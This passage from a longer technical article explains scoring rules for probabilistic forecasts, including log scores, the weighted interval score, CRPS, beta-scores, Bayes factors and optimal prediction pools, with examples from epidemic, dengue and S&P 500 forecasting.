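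Even a strictly proper score encourages honesty only in forecasters who want the highest expected score, which is a different aim from coming first. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues show in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that when the highest total score wins, truthful reporting is not guaranteed, no matter how many events the contest covers.

### Why a proper local score must be a logarithm

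A score can be local without being proper. If the score were the probability that the forecast gave to the observed outcome, a forecaster who thought one outcome had a 60% chance and the other 40% would get the highest expected score by reporting 100% and 0%.

Requiring both properties leaves almost no choice. Suppose there are at least three bins, and the score is s(p), where p is the reported probability of the bin that occurred. A forecaster with beliefs b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on chooses the reported probabilities pᵢ to maximise

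Σᵢ bᵢ s(pᵢ), with the pᵢ adding up to 1.

At the best choice, moving a little probability from one bin to another brings no gain, so bᵢ × s′(pᵢ) has the same value for every bin, where s′ is the slope of s. For honesty to be best, this must hold when each pᵢ equals bᵢ, whatever the beliefs are. The slope at b must then be a constant divided by b, which makes s logarithmic. Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved this in 1966 for scores that have a slope everywhere. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* shows that the result holds without that condition.

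Locality is appealing because the score depends only on the probability a forecaster gave to the observed outcome. Two forecasters who gave that outcome the same probability get the same score, however they divided the rest among the other outcomes. Critics object that a local score therefore ignores the probabilities of events that could have happened but did not, as Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2019) explain in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*.

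### One improbable outcome

A logarithm changes quickly near zero, so one event can decide a ranking. Suppose team A gives 40% to the correct bin in each of 29 weeks and team B gives 30%. Team A leads by 8.3 nats. In week 30, team B again gives the correct bin 30%, but team A gives it a probability of 1 in 20,000. Team A scores 8.7 nats less than team B that week and loses its whole lead. If team A had given the bin a probability of zero, it would have fallen behind however large its lead, unless the score had a floor. Log scores this extreme are also hard to compute accurately from posterior draws.

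Choi, Spencer and Dey (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Predictive Model Selection using Bregman Divergence*, found the same effect in forensic data. They compared four models of where cuts and holes appear on shoe soles, using 625 marks from a synthetic version of a real database. Two of the models assumed that marks appear only on or next to parts of the sole that touch the ground, and gave practically no probability to anywhere else. One of the 625 marks was outside those areas. Under the log score, that mark alone made the two models rank below the other two, although their assumption improved the predictions for the vast majority of the other marks.

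It is debatable whether the score is at fault here. The two models ruled out an event that happened. Giving a small probability to marks elsewhere on the sole would have removed most of the penalty and made the models more accurate.

### Quantiles and the weighted interval score

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of deaths and hospital admissions in the United States, asked each team for a median and 11 central intervals with stated probabilities from 10% to 98%. The median and the interval endpoints make 23 quantiles, which are values that the outcome should fall below with a given probability. The hub could not easily use bins because the counts varied too much between places and over time, and teams were working under time pressure.

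Quantiles alone do not determine a log score. Bracher and colleagues considered approximating it and thought there was probably a workable way to fill in the density between quantiles. Outside the 98% interval, however, any density would depend on strong assumptions about the tails. With more than 50 states and territories, even a perfectly calibrated model would have about one outcome a week outside that interval, and such outcomes strongly affect the average log score.

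The hub therefore used the weighted interval score (WIS), which needs only the quantiles. It combines the scores of separate intervals. For a central interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the interval score is

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the interval, or zero if y is inside).

Lower is better. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so every unit outside the interval costs 10. An 80% interval from 87 to 113 scores 26 if the outcome is 105, and 26 + 10 × 37 = 396 if the outcome is 150. The WIS averages K such intervals and the absolute error of the median m:

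WIS = [½ |y − m| + Σₖ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ] / (K + ½)

The hub used K = 11. If a team gave only a median, the WIS would equal its absolute error, so the score has the same units as the data. Bracher and colleagues computed it for two models that forecast the 2016–17 flu season one week ahead, and got averages of 0.25 and 0.35 percentage points. Because the formula separates width from misses, they could see that the second model scored worse because more outcomes fell outside its intervals, which were about as wide as the first model's.

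With many evenly spaced intervals, the WIS approaches the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which applies to a complete distribution:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be x or less, and 1{x ≥ y} is 0 below the observed value y and 1 at y and above. A perfect forecast would jump from 0 to 1 at y. The CRPS adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and that jump, so lower is again better. It is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean, but it is not local.

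### A near miss and a far miss

For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the integral has a formula. With z = (y − μ)/σ,

CRPS = σ × [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π]

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. Take two forecasts of hospital admissions, both centred on 100, one with σ = 10 and the other with σ = 20. An outcome of 105 is a near miss, and an outcome of 150 is a far one.

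| Outcome | Log score, σ = 10 | Log score, σ = 20 | CRPS, σ = 10 | CRPS, σ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | −3.35 | −3.95 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| 150 | −15.72 | −7.04 | 44.4 | 38.8 |
| 200 | −53.22 | −16.41 | 94.4 | 88.7 |

Both scores favour the narrow forecast after the near miss and the wide one after a far miss, but by different amounts. Under the log score, one outcome of 150 cancels the lead the narrow forecast gains from 14 near misses, and one outcome of 200 cancels the lead from 61. Under the CRPS, either far miss cancels the lead from only about three. Each forecast's CRPS keeps growing with the size of the miss, but the gap between the two never exceeds 10/√π, or 5.64, which limits how much a single outcome can count against the narrow forecast.

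### Severity or robustness

The CRPS and WIS are sensitive to distance, which means that probability close to the outcome counts for more than probability far from it. Bracher and colleagues give an example with hospital beds. Forecast F has a mean of 60 patients, and forecast G has a mean of 80 and is narrower. The outcome is 190. F has the better log score, −9.37 against −9.69, because its slightly heavier tail gave 190 about 1.4 times as much probability. G has the better WIS, 88.9 against 105.3 (lower is better; figures from Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022, in *Correction*). A hospital that prepared for the 95th percentile would have had far too few beds under either forecast, but G was more useful because it would have led to 128 beds rather than 118.

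But users sometimes need the log score's heavy penalties. Bracher and colleagues also compared 26 models from the 2016–17 FluSight challenge under six scores. Two related models had fairly accurate centres, but their distributions were too narrow and their tails too thin. They did comparatively well on CRPS, WIS and absolute error, but exceptionally badly on the log score. Anyone using them to judge how bad the season might get would have been overconfident. Bracher and colleagues accept that the CRPS can seem lenient, and that the log score may be more appropriate when a single misguided forecast has severe consequences.

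In that comparison, the choice of score mattered less for the top ranks, since all six scores picked the same three models as the best. WIS also agreed very closely with the multibin log score, so organisers who want to tolerate small misses can use WIS, which is a proper score.

The statistician Robert Winkler argued that local scores suit inference, while sensitivity to distance is reasonable for many decisions. Krüger and colleagues consider the choice ultimately subjective. For decisions, scoring the decision itself can make the choice less subjective. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (Gerding, Reich and colleagues, 2024) proposes scores tied to the allocation of resources.

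When the CRPS and WIS are measured in deaths, large states and bad weeks dominate the average. Bracher and colleagues defend this, arguing that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur should be penalized more than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. Differences in log score do not depend on the units, so a small state can affect a ranking as much as a large one. Real World Data Science's *Choosing the right forecast* (2023) describes how Bolin and Wallin rescaled the CRPS so that its size no longer depends on the scale of the forecast, found that the result was still sensitive to outliers, and devised a robust version.

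Cooke (2022), in *Comment on Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, objects that interval scores can reward overconfidence. Suppose an outcome is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An honest 90% interval, from 0.05 to 0.95, has an expected score of 0.95. An expert who claims a 40% chance that the outcome will be exactly 0.5 gets a better (lower) expected score of 0.83. But an honest 40% interval, from 0.3 to 0.7, would do better still, at 0.70. The example shows that scores for intervals with different stated probabilities are not comparable. This problem hardly affects the hub, which required the same 11 intervals from every team.

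Cooke's other objection also applies to the log score. An expert who gives heads a probability of ½ on each of 100 tosses gets the same total score for 100 heads as for 50 heads and 50 tails. Adding up scores does not test whether the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so calibration needs a separate check.

FluSight has since moved to the WIS and makes such a check. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) evaluated forecasts of weekly hospital admissions by WIS, relative WIS, and coverage, the share of outcomes that fell inside the stated intervals. Only 6 of 23 models beat the baseline model in 2021–22, and 12 of 18 did in 2022–23. A baseline is useful because a low WIS can be easy to get. *Multi-model approach to understand and predict past and future dengue epidemic dynamics* reports that repeating past values can score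 reasonably well over short horizons. Organisers can change the rules between seasons, so the hubs may apply different ones in 2026.

### Point errors and log scores for dengue in Florida

Hosseini, Cohnstaedt and Scoglio (2025), in *A two-parameter, minimal-data model to predict dengue cases*, forecast cumulative cases in four outbreaks in Florida in 2022 and 2023 and scored the forecasts with both RMSE and a binned log score. They assumed that the total follows an S-shaped logistic curve. One version of their model takes the curve's value as the mean of a Poisson distribution. A Bayesian version adds uncertainty about the reported counts and the final size of the outbreak. They scored both versions with a window that expanded by a week at a time. Most of the bins near the current total were five cases wide, and the log score had a floor of −10, as in FluSight.

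In the third outbreak, the Bayesian version did better on both measures. Its RMSE one week ahead was 1.73, compared with 1.80 for the Poisson version, and it had the better log score in seven of eight weeks. Elsewhere the paper gives the Poisson version an RMSE of 4.36 for this outbreak, but that appears to be an error, since it matches the version's figure for forecasts three weeks ahead in the first outbreak.

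In the second outbreak, the Bayesian version had a higher one-week-ahead RMSE than the Poisson version (5.23 compared with 1.76) but a better log score in 23 of 38 weeks. This may be partly because large errors dominate RMSE, while a count of weeks gives every week equal weight. The Bayesian errors were mostly three cases or fewer until week 55, then rose to 12 or 13 near the end. Small misses can also have little effect on the binned log score, because a forecast can be off by a few cases and still put most of its probability in the right bin.

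The divergence may also be partly an artefact, because Hosseini and colleagues do not make clear how far ahead the Bayesian forecasts were made. The second outbreak had 38 Bayesian forecasts, the same as the number of Poisson forecasts made four weeks ahead, which had an RMSE of 5.31. If those Poisson forecasts are the right comparison, the Bayesian and Poisson point errors were about equal.

The Bayesian version had the better log score in 36 of 60 weeks across the last three outbreaks. The total score would be more informative than this count, because one very low score can outweigh small advantages in many other weeks.

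### Limiting the influence of one observation

A floor limits the damage from one outcome but makes the score improper. In June 2026, Choi and colleagues proposed a way to limit it with a strictly proper score. They replace the log score with a member of a family based on Bregman divergences, which are measures of the difference between two distributions that include the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Their main choice is the β-score. For a predictive density p and outcome y, it is

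S(p, y) = p(y)^(β−1) / (β − 1) − (1/β) ∫ p(t)^β dt

As β approaches 1, the β-score ranks forecasts as the log score does. When β is above 1, the first term falls only to zero as p(y) approaches zero, so the penalty is bounded. The integral keeps the score proper but depends on the whole density, so the score is no longer local.

For binned forecasts with β = 2, the β-score is p(y) − ½ Σᵢ pᵢ², which lies between −½ and ½. Reducing the observed bin's probability from 1% to 0.001% lowers the log score by 6.9 nats but lowers the β-score by only about 0.01, apart from any change in the sum.

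Choi and colleagues also fit each model with the score they use to evaluate it. They replace the log density of each observation in Bayes' rule with its β-score, which reduces the influence of outliers on the posterior. They then score each observation by leave-one-out cross-validation.

On 85 measurements of how fast a bacterium grows at different temperatures, a model made of two straight lines beat a smooth curve by 16.09 nats under the log score, with a standard error of 7.70. The smooth curve won at every tested value of β above 1. Three of the 85 observations accounted for 21% of the total absolute difference between the models under the log score, and for 5.3% at β = 2. The shoe-sole ranking also reversed, with the models that restricted marks to areas near contact with the ground ranking higher.

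Their simulation shows the drawback of this robustness. They drew 80% of the data from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and 20% from one with a standard deviation of 10, both centred on zero. One model was normal with a standard deviation of 1, so it described most of the data well. The other had heavy tails but was wrongly centred at 3. In large samples, the log score increasingly selected the heavy-tailed model, while the larger values of β selected the normal one. Yet the normal model, when centred on zero, gives a probability of only 0.3% to values more than 3 units from zero, where about 15% of the data lie.

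Ignoring those values is sensible if they are recording errors, but if they are real surges in hospital admissions, the model that β-scoring selects would leave a hospital badly unprepared. Choi and colleagues recommend reporting results for a range of β that includes the log score, and checking whether the ranking changes. If it does, a modeller can look at the few observations that cause the change and decide whether they are errors or events that the model should have allowed for.

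## Daily stock returns: ranking and combining models day by day

Daily stock returns provide thousands of outcomes to score, and a few of them are extreme. Geweke and Amisano (2010), in *Comparing and evaluating Bayesian predictive distributions of asset returns*, used log scores to compare five Bayesian models of daily returns on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, from 1976 through 2005. They tested the models' calibration separately. Geweke and Amisano (2009), in *Optimal Prediction Pools*, scored six models of S&P 500 returns over the same years and then combined them.

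### Six models and 7,324 forecasts

The return on day t is 100 × log(pₜ/pₜ₋₁), where pₜ is the closing level of the index, which is close to the percentage change. The average return is near zero, and past returns are of little help in predicting its direction. The models therefore differ mainly in how they forecast volatility (the typical size of a day's movement) and in how much probability they assign to very large movements.

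- The Gaussian model uses one normal distribution for every day.
- GARCH also uses a normal distribution, but its variance depends on the previous day's variance and squared surprise, so volatility stays high for a while after a large movement.
- EGARCH is a variant in which a fall can raise volatility more than an equally large rise.
- t-GARCH replaces the normal distribution with Student's t, which has heavier tails.
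- The stochastic volatility model (SV) gives volatility random shocks of its own, so past returns do not determine it exactly.
- The hierarchical Markov normal mixture (HMNM) assumes that the market moves between hidden states, each with its own mixture of normal distributions.

Geweke and Amisano fitted each model to a rolling window of 1,250 trading days, about five years. The first window ended on 14 December 1976, and each model forecast the return for 15 December. They then moved the window forward one day at a time, refitting the models and forecasting the next return, until 16 December 2005. A model's one-step predictive likelihood is the density it gives to a day's actual return, using only earlier returns. For t-GARCH, SV and HMNM, they averaged this density over posterior draws. For the other three models, they used plug-in distributions based on maximum likelihood estimates.

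| Model | Total log score | Nats behind t-GARCH |
|---|---|---|
| t-GARCH | −9,317.50 | 0 |
| HMNM | −9,336.60 | 19.10 |
| SV | −9,460.93 | 143.43 |
| EGARCH | −9,549.41 | 231.91 |
| GARCH | −9,574.41 | 256.91 |
| Gaussian | −10,570.80 | 1,253.30 |

t-GARCH leads HMNM by 0.0026 nats a day, so it gave a typical return about 0.26% more density. Over 7,324 days, the lead adds up to 19 nats, or a factor of about 200 million in density. Whether 19 nats is more than chance depends on how much the daily differences vary.

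The ranking also depends on how much history is used to fit the models. Geweke and Amisano (2007), in *Hierarchical Markov Normal Mixture Models with Applications to Financial Asset Returns*, ran a similar comparison with both a rolling window and an expanding one. With the rolling window, t-GARCH was slightly ahead of the best HMNM. With the expanding window, the HMNM versions that allow serial correlation gained about 200 nats, and the best of them beat every rival by more than 200. t-GARCH was the only rival that did not improve. HMNM has dozens of parameters, and the five years of returns in the rolling window may be too few to estimate them well.

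### The days that decide a total

The lowest daily return of the twentieth century was −22.90, on 19 October 1987. Geweke and Amisano give the century's daily returns a mean of 0.0157 and a standard deviation of 1.036, so this return was 22 standard deviations below the mean. A normal forecast with this mean and standard deviation would have scored about −246, and a Student's t forecast with the same mean and standard deviation and five degrees of freedom would have scored about −16. That difference of 230 nats on one day is nearly as large as t-GARCH's lead over GARCH in 29 years. GARCH would have scored higher than the fixed normal forecast if volatility had already risen before the crash.

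Other studies also find the largest gaps between models in turbulent periods. *Efficient Bayesian estimation for GARCH-type models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019) scores forecasts of monthly stock returns from March 1943 to January 2018. All the models score lower when volatility spikes, but in most of those months GARCH and a close relative score below BEGE, a model with separate sources of good and bad volatility.

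*Sparse Bayesian time-varying covariance estimation in many dimensions* (2016) jointly forecasts the returns of 300 S&P 500 stocks. Its baseline is 300 separate stochastic volatility models, and the alternatives add common factors that let the stocks move together. The factors helped most on 8 August 2011, when US markets fell sharply after Standard and Poor's downgraded US government debt. The third-largest gain came on 4 August. Stocks often become more correlated in a crisis, so a model that treats them separately gives too little probability to all 300 falling at once.

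A running total shows when a lead arises. For models A and B, it is

D(u) = Σₜ [log p_A(yₜ) − log p_B(yₜ)], with t running from s + 1 to u.

Here s is the last day before scoring begins. When the line rises, A is forecasting better, and when it falls, B is. A sudden jump comes from one day or a few. Suppose D ends at +20. The line may have climbed by 0.02 a day for 1,000 days, or it may have drifted down to −40 and then jumped by 60 in a crash. In the second case, B was the better forecaster on most days, and A leads only because of its forecast for the crash. An investor worried about ruin might still choose A, but would not see from the total alone that there was a choice to make.

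*Inference on Self-Exciting Jumps in Prices and Volatility using High Frequency Measures* (2014) uses this plot because a single full-sample total doesn't show how relative performance changes over time. *Bayesian Dynamic Modeling of Realized Volatility in Financial Asset Price Forecasting* (2026) plots running totals for the S&P index and nine exchange-traded funds from January 2010. With all ten lines on one graph, a reader can see whether a model's advantage is general or comes from one or two assets. One of the paper's three models was most dominant for the index and a technology fund.

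### A calibration check on the leading model

As the earlier example of 100 coin tosses showed, adding up log scores does not test calibration. Geweke and Amisano therefore also used the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the forecast probability of a return no higher than the one that occurred:

uₜ = P(ỹₜ ≤ yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

A value of 0.03 means the return fell in the lowest 3% of the forecast distribution. If the forecasts are right, the values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about a tenth of them lie below 0.1 and another tenth above 0.9. For one-day forecasts, the values should also be independent from day to day.

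In the 2007 paper, HMNM passed the first test because its one-day PIT values were close to evenly spread. It failed the second because those values were positively autocorrelated, so a return high in its forecast distribution tended to be followed by another. The forecasts therefore missed some of the dependence between days. The PIT values also became less evenly spread as the horizon lengthened towards ten days.

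Geweke and Amisano then compared returns simulated from the fitted model with real returns. In several periods, the simulated returns had markedly less serial correlation and a weaker leverage effect (the tendency of volatility to rise after prices fall) than the real returns. Despite these faults, HMNM had the highest expanding-window score of all the models.

### From daily scores to the marginal likelihood

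When a model starts from its prior and updates after every observation, its one-step scores have a direct link to Bayesian model probabilities. By the definition of conditional density,

p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) = p(y₁, …, yₜ) / p(y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Multiplying these ratios from t = 1 to T cancels every density except p(y₁, …, y_T). Taking logarithms gives

Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) = log p(y₁, …, y_T) = log ∫ p(y₁, …, y_T | θ) p(θ) dθ

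The integral is the marginal likelihood, the model's density for the whole data set averaged over the prior on its parameters. The first term in the sum scores a forecast made from the prior alone.

As a simple check, suppose a coin has an unknown chance of heads θ, the prior for θ is uniform between 0 and 1, and three tosses give heads, heads and tails. The model's probability for the first head is 1/2. After one head, its probability for another is 2/3, and after two heads, its probability for tails is 1/4. The product of these probabilities is 1/12, which equals the marginal likelihood, the integral of θ²(1 − θ) from 0 to 1.

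The Bayes factor for model A over model B is the ratio of their marginal likelihoods, so its log is the difference between their total one-step scores, counted from the first observation. Multiplying the Bayes factor by the prior odds, the odds on A before seeing the data, gives the posterior odds. If the prior odds are even, a lead of 3 nats makes A about 20 times as probable as B.

This identity does not hold for rolling windows, because each forecast ignores the older returns. Geweke and Amisano acknowledge this in the 2009 paper, but they still think the lead of 19 nats strongly suggests overwhelming odds for t-GARCH in a formal Bayesian comparison. However, their 2007 paper used expanding windows, which include all earlier data as a Bayes factor does, and there HMNM was more than 200 nats ahead of t-GARCH, although t-GARCH was fitted by maximum likelihood.

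### What a vague prior costs

The forecasts for the first few observations depend heavily on the prior. Suppose the data are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, and the prior for the mean is normal, centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 10. Doubling the prior's standard deviation to 20 has this effect on the first two scores:

| Observation | Prior width 10 | Prior width 20 |
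|---|---|---|
| First, 0.5 | −3.228 | −3.916 |
| Second, 1.5 | −1.517 | −1.516 |

The wider prior lowers the first score by 0.69 nats, which is log 2, and barely changes the second. Doubling the width of a vague prior halves its density near the values that the data support. The marginal likelihood averages the likelihood over the prior, so it halves too. After one observation, the posterior for the mean is nearly the same under both priors.

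Doubling the width of a vague prior lowers the log marginal likelihood by about 0.69 nats per parameter. Doubling the widths for 28 parameters would lower it by 19.4 nats, more than the lead of t-GARCH over HMNM, but would hardly affect the forecasts of a model fitted to years of data. As the priors become infinitely wide, the marginal likelihood falls to zero no matter how well the fitted model describes the data. Statisticians call this Bartlett's paradox.

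Leaving out a training period of s observations removes most of this cost. The sum of the remaining scores is

log p(yₛ₊₁, …, y_T | y₁, …, yₛ) = log p(y₁, …, y_T) − log p(y₁, …, yₛ)

Doubling the prior's width lowers both terms on the right by about the same amount, so their difference hardly changes. *Dealing with Stochastic Volatility in Time Series Using the R Package stochvol* (2019) describes the training period as prior information and starts scoring at observation s + 1. The 2026 study of realized volatility likewise resets its totals at the start of 2010 and uses the posterior from earlier data as the new prior.

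The training period has to be long enough to inform every parameter that matters. Five years of daily returns give a good estimate of ordinary volatility but may contain no crash. A parameter that governs the size of crashes could then stay close to its prior until the first crash, and the score for that day would still depend on the prior.

### Bayes factors or held-out scores

The argument for Bayes factors is that a model includes its prior. A model that spreads its prior over a wide range of parameter values makes poor early forecasts, and a Bayes factor penalizes the model for them. Bayes factors also convert directly into the probability of each model, and if one of the models is true, its probability normally approaches one as data accumulate.

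Suppose the true mean in the earlier example is zero. Model A fixes the mean at zero, while model B estimates it, with a prior standard deviation of 10. After 100 observations, the expected log Bayes factor in favour of A is 4.1 nats. The first observation contributes 1.8 of these nats, and the first 50 together contribute 3.8. A modeller who trains both models on 50 observations and scores them on the next 50 can expect A to lead by only about 0.35 nats, which chance can easily reverse.

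Critics of leave-one-out cross-validation similarly object that it does not favour a simpler true model strongly enough. A reply, *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, accepts this as a known limitation when researchers use the method in a way the reply does not recommend, but disagrees with the conclusions the critics draw from their experiments. It adds that cross-validation is also useful for estimating how well a single model predicts and for checking that model.

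The argument for held-out scores starts with priors. Geweke and Amisano note in 2007 that modellers always choose proper priors with reference to the data, and that marginal likelihoods can be extremely sensitive to this choice, while the fitted model's forecasts usually are not. Changing a prior standard deviation from 10 to 20 changes the Bayes factor by a factor of two, though few modellers would defend one value over the other. The marginal likelihood is also much harder to compute than an ordinary forecast. For most economic series, nobody believes any of the candidate models is true, so the probability that each one is true has no obvious use.

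The held-out score is easier to justify than the Bayes factor for choosing a forecasting model. Models A and B make almost the same forecasts after 50 observations, so choosing B by mistake makes the forecasts only slightly worse. A scientist who wants to know whether the mean is exactly zero has more reason to use a Bayes factor, but must be able to defend the width of the prior.

### Several steps ahead

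The link to the marginal likelihood holds for one-step forecasts because each forecast uses every earlier observation. Forecasts k steps ahead leave out the k − 1 observations just before the target. With k = 2, the forecast of y₃ uses only y₁, and the forecast of y₄ uses only y₁ and y₂. The product of these densities is not the joint density of the series, so the sum of their logarithms is not a log marginal likelihood.

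Economists often report the k-step-ahead predictive density, which measures how well a model forecasts at that horizon. The usual calculation simulates the observations between the forecast date and the target for each posterior draw, computes the density of the target given that simulated path, and averages these densities over the draws.

Pajor, Osiewalski and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian ex Post Evaluation of Recursive Multi-Step-Ahead Density Prediction*, object that the average k-step score has no direct Bayesian interpretation. They propose adding two log Bayes factors at each forecast date and averaging the sums over all dates. The first compares the models' k-step forecasts from that date. The second, the updating effect, compares their one-step forecasts of all the observations since evaluation began, and is the amount by which those observations have changed the log odds between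 the models.

Among 17 models of US unemployment, inflation and interest rates tested on quarterly data from 2002 to 2015, the best model for forecasts one quarter ahead had GARCH-type volatility and Student's t shocks. It ranked eighth for forecasts four to eight quarters ahead. The best model for forecasts eight quarters ahead had a single stochastic volatility factor for all three series, and it ranked eleventh one quarter ahead.

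| | Student's t model's lead over the single-factor model, in nats |
|---|---|
| One-quarter forecasts, average | 0.29 |
| Eight-quarter forecasts, average | −0.19 |
| Updating effect, average | 6.38 |
| Combined measure, eight quarters | 6.19 |

Pajor and colleagues use base-10 logarithms, but the table gives their results in nats. The Student's t model ranks first on the combined measure at every horizon, but almost all of its lead comes from the updating effect, which is a running total of one-step scores. The plain eight-quarter score is more useful for forecasts two years ahead, although 49 overlapping forecasts are weak evidence for a lead of 0.19.

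The combined measure did have an advantage in simulations, where Pajor and colleagues knew which model had generated the data. It ranked the true model first at every horizon from one to eight, while the plain k-step score sometimes ranked another model first. But the wrong model never led by more than about 0.02 nats per forecast, so choosing it would have made almost no difference to forecast accuracy.

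Joint scores for blocks of k observations also keep the Bayesian interpretation. If the blocks do not overlap and together cover the series from its first observation, their scores sum to the log marginal likelihood. One-step forecast scores have the same sum, so the block total does not separately measure performance at longer horizons.

### Choosing weights for a pool

A forecaster does not have to pick one model. A prediction pool is a weighted average of the models' predictive densities:

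p(yₜ) = Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and the weights adding up to 1.

The optimal pool uses the weights with the highest total log score over past forecasts:

w* = the weights that maximise Σₜ log [ Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ]

Stacking of predictive distributions uses the same formula, usually with leave-one-out densities instead of one-step forecasts. The calculation uses only the densities the models assigned to the observed values, so the models don't need to be refitted. Finding the optimal weights for the six S&P 500 models took 0.22 seconds.

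Bayesian model averaging also takes a weighted average, but it weights each model by its posterior probability. If we treat t-GARCH's lead of 19.1 nats over HMNM as a log Bayes factor and start from even odds, HMNM gets a weight of about 5 in a billion. The optimal pool of the same two models gives HMNM a weight of 0.289 and scores −9,284.72, which is 33 nats better than t-GARCH alone. Model averaging assumes that one of the models is true and puts more and more weight on the most likely one. The optimal pool doesn't assume this, but if one of the models is true, the pool's weights also converge on that model.

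### Why a lower-scoring model can earn weight

Suppose half of all days are calm and half turbulent, and two models give these densities to the returns that occur:

| | Calm day | Turbulent day | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.40 | 0.10 | −1.609 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.18 | −1.662 |
| 62.5% A, 37.5% B | 0.325 | 0.13 | −1.582 |

Model A scores higher than model B, but a pool of the two scores higher than A alone. Adding some of B to A lowers the predictive density by 19% on calm days and raises it by 30% on turbulent days.

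Calculus gives the general condition. If A starts with all the weight, moving a small weight ε to B changes the total log score by about

ε × Σₜ [ p_B(yₜ) / p_A(yₜ) − 1 ]

Model B therefore gets weight whenever p_B/p_A averages more than 1 over the scored days. In the example, the ratio is 0.5 on calm days and 1.8 on turbulent days, which average 1.15. B has the higher log score only if log(p_B/p_A) averages more than zero, which is harder to achieve because large ratios count for less after taking logarithms. A model that is slightly worse on most days and much better on a few can meet the first condition and fail the second.

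In the full S&P 500 pool, three of the six models earned weight. Geweke and Amisano also removed each of the three in turn and found the best weights for the remaining five:

| Pool | EGARCH | t-GARCH | HMNM | GARCH | Total log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six models | 0.319 | 0.417 | 0.264 | 0 | −9,264.83 |
| Without t-GARCH | 0.471 | – | 0.529 | 0 | −9,280.34 |
| Without EGARCH | – | 0.653 | 0.286 | 0.060 | −9,284.30 |
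| Without HMNM | 0.323 | 0.677 | – | 0 | −9,296.08 |

The full pool scores 53 nats higher than t-GARCH, the best single model. EGARCH gets nearly a third of the pool's weight and SV gets none, even though SV alone scores 88 nats higher than EGARCH alone. This is plausibly because EGARCH, unlike GARCH and t-GARCH, lets price falls and rises affect volatility differently, while SV mostly duplicates what t-GARCH and HMNM already provide.

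The weights do not measure how much each model contributes to the pool. HMNM has the smallest positive weight, but removing it lowers the pool's log score by 31 nats, compared with 19 for EGARCH and 16 for t-GARCH. Even without t-GARCH, the pool scores 37 nats higher than t-GARCH alone.

The highest-scoring model can get no weight in the best combination. Geweke and Amisano give an example with two days and three models. The first model gives the outcome a density of 0.4 on both days, the second gives 0.1 and then 1, and the third gives 1 and then 0.1. The first model has the highest score, −1.83 compared with −2.30 for each of the others. But an equal mix of the second and third has a density of 0.55 on both days and scores −1.20, and putting any weight on the first model would lower that score. With only two models, the one with the higher score always gets some weight.

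### Weights in real time

The figures in the table use weights fitted to all 7,324 days. Geweke and Amisano also recalculated the weights every day using only past scores. The weights changed substantially over the years, but the total score was −9,267.82, only 3 nats lower than with the full-sample weights. Equal weights on EGARCH, t-GARCH and HMNM scored −9,265.62, slightly better than the daily recalculation. That comparison favors equal weights, because these three models were chosen using the full sample. Still, it suggests that the choice of models matters more than the exact weights for these returns.

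In the published version, *Optimal prediction pools* (2011), Geweke and Amisano keep the finding that clearly inferior models can receive positive weight, and they treat a pool's advantage as a sign that a better model is possible. In one simulation, each day's value has a mean of 1 if the previous value was positive and −1 if it was negative, with a standard deviation of 1. Two models ignore the previous value, one with a mean of 1 or higher and the other with a mean of −1 or lower.

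| Forecast | Expected log score per day |
|---|---|
| Either model alone | −1.974 |
| Equal pool of the two | −1.866 |
| Mixture of the two, with all parameters fitted together | −1.756 |
| True process | −1.419 |

Pooling closes about a fifth of the gap between either model and the truth. Fitting the two parts jointly closes more of it, because neither part has to describe all the data alone, so each can have a smaller variance. Closing the rest requires a model that uses the previous day's value.

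## Outliers and simulated forecasts: computing the score from draws

For t-GARCH and two of the other S&P 500 models, Geweke and Amisano scored each return by averaging the model's density over posterior draws. Many forecasters instead simulate future values and estimate the density from the simulated values. The same model can get different scores for the same outcome, depending on the method and the particular draws. The differences are usually small for typical outcomes, but they can reach several nats for outliers (outcomes far from the centre of the forecast).

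### Three estimates of the same density

Krüger and colleagues compare three ways to estimate the density at an outcome y from m posterior draws:

- The parameter-draw average is the standard formula, (1/m) Σᵢ p(y | θᵢ).
- A kernel estimate starts from one simulated outcome per draw. It centres a narrow normal curve of width h on each simulated outcome and averages the heights of these curves at y.
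- A normal approximation fits a single normal curve to the mean and standard deviation of the simulated outcomes and takes its height at y.

The parameter-draw average requires a formula for the density of the outcome given the parameters. Forecasters may not have one if the target is a complicated function of the series, such as the highest weekly number of admissions in a flu season. If they do have one, simulating outcomes only adds randomness.

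Kernel estimates are least reliable in the tails. A common rule sets the bandwidth h to about 1.06 × m^(−1/5) standard deviations, which is 0.15 for m = 20,000 simulated outcomes. If the actual outcome is one standard deviation beyond the most extreme simulated one, it is nearly seven bandwidths from the centre of the nearest kernel, where that kernel's log density is 23 nats below its peak. The score then depends mostly on the choice of h.

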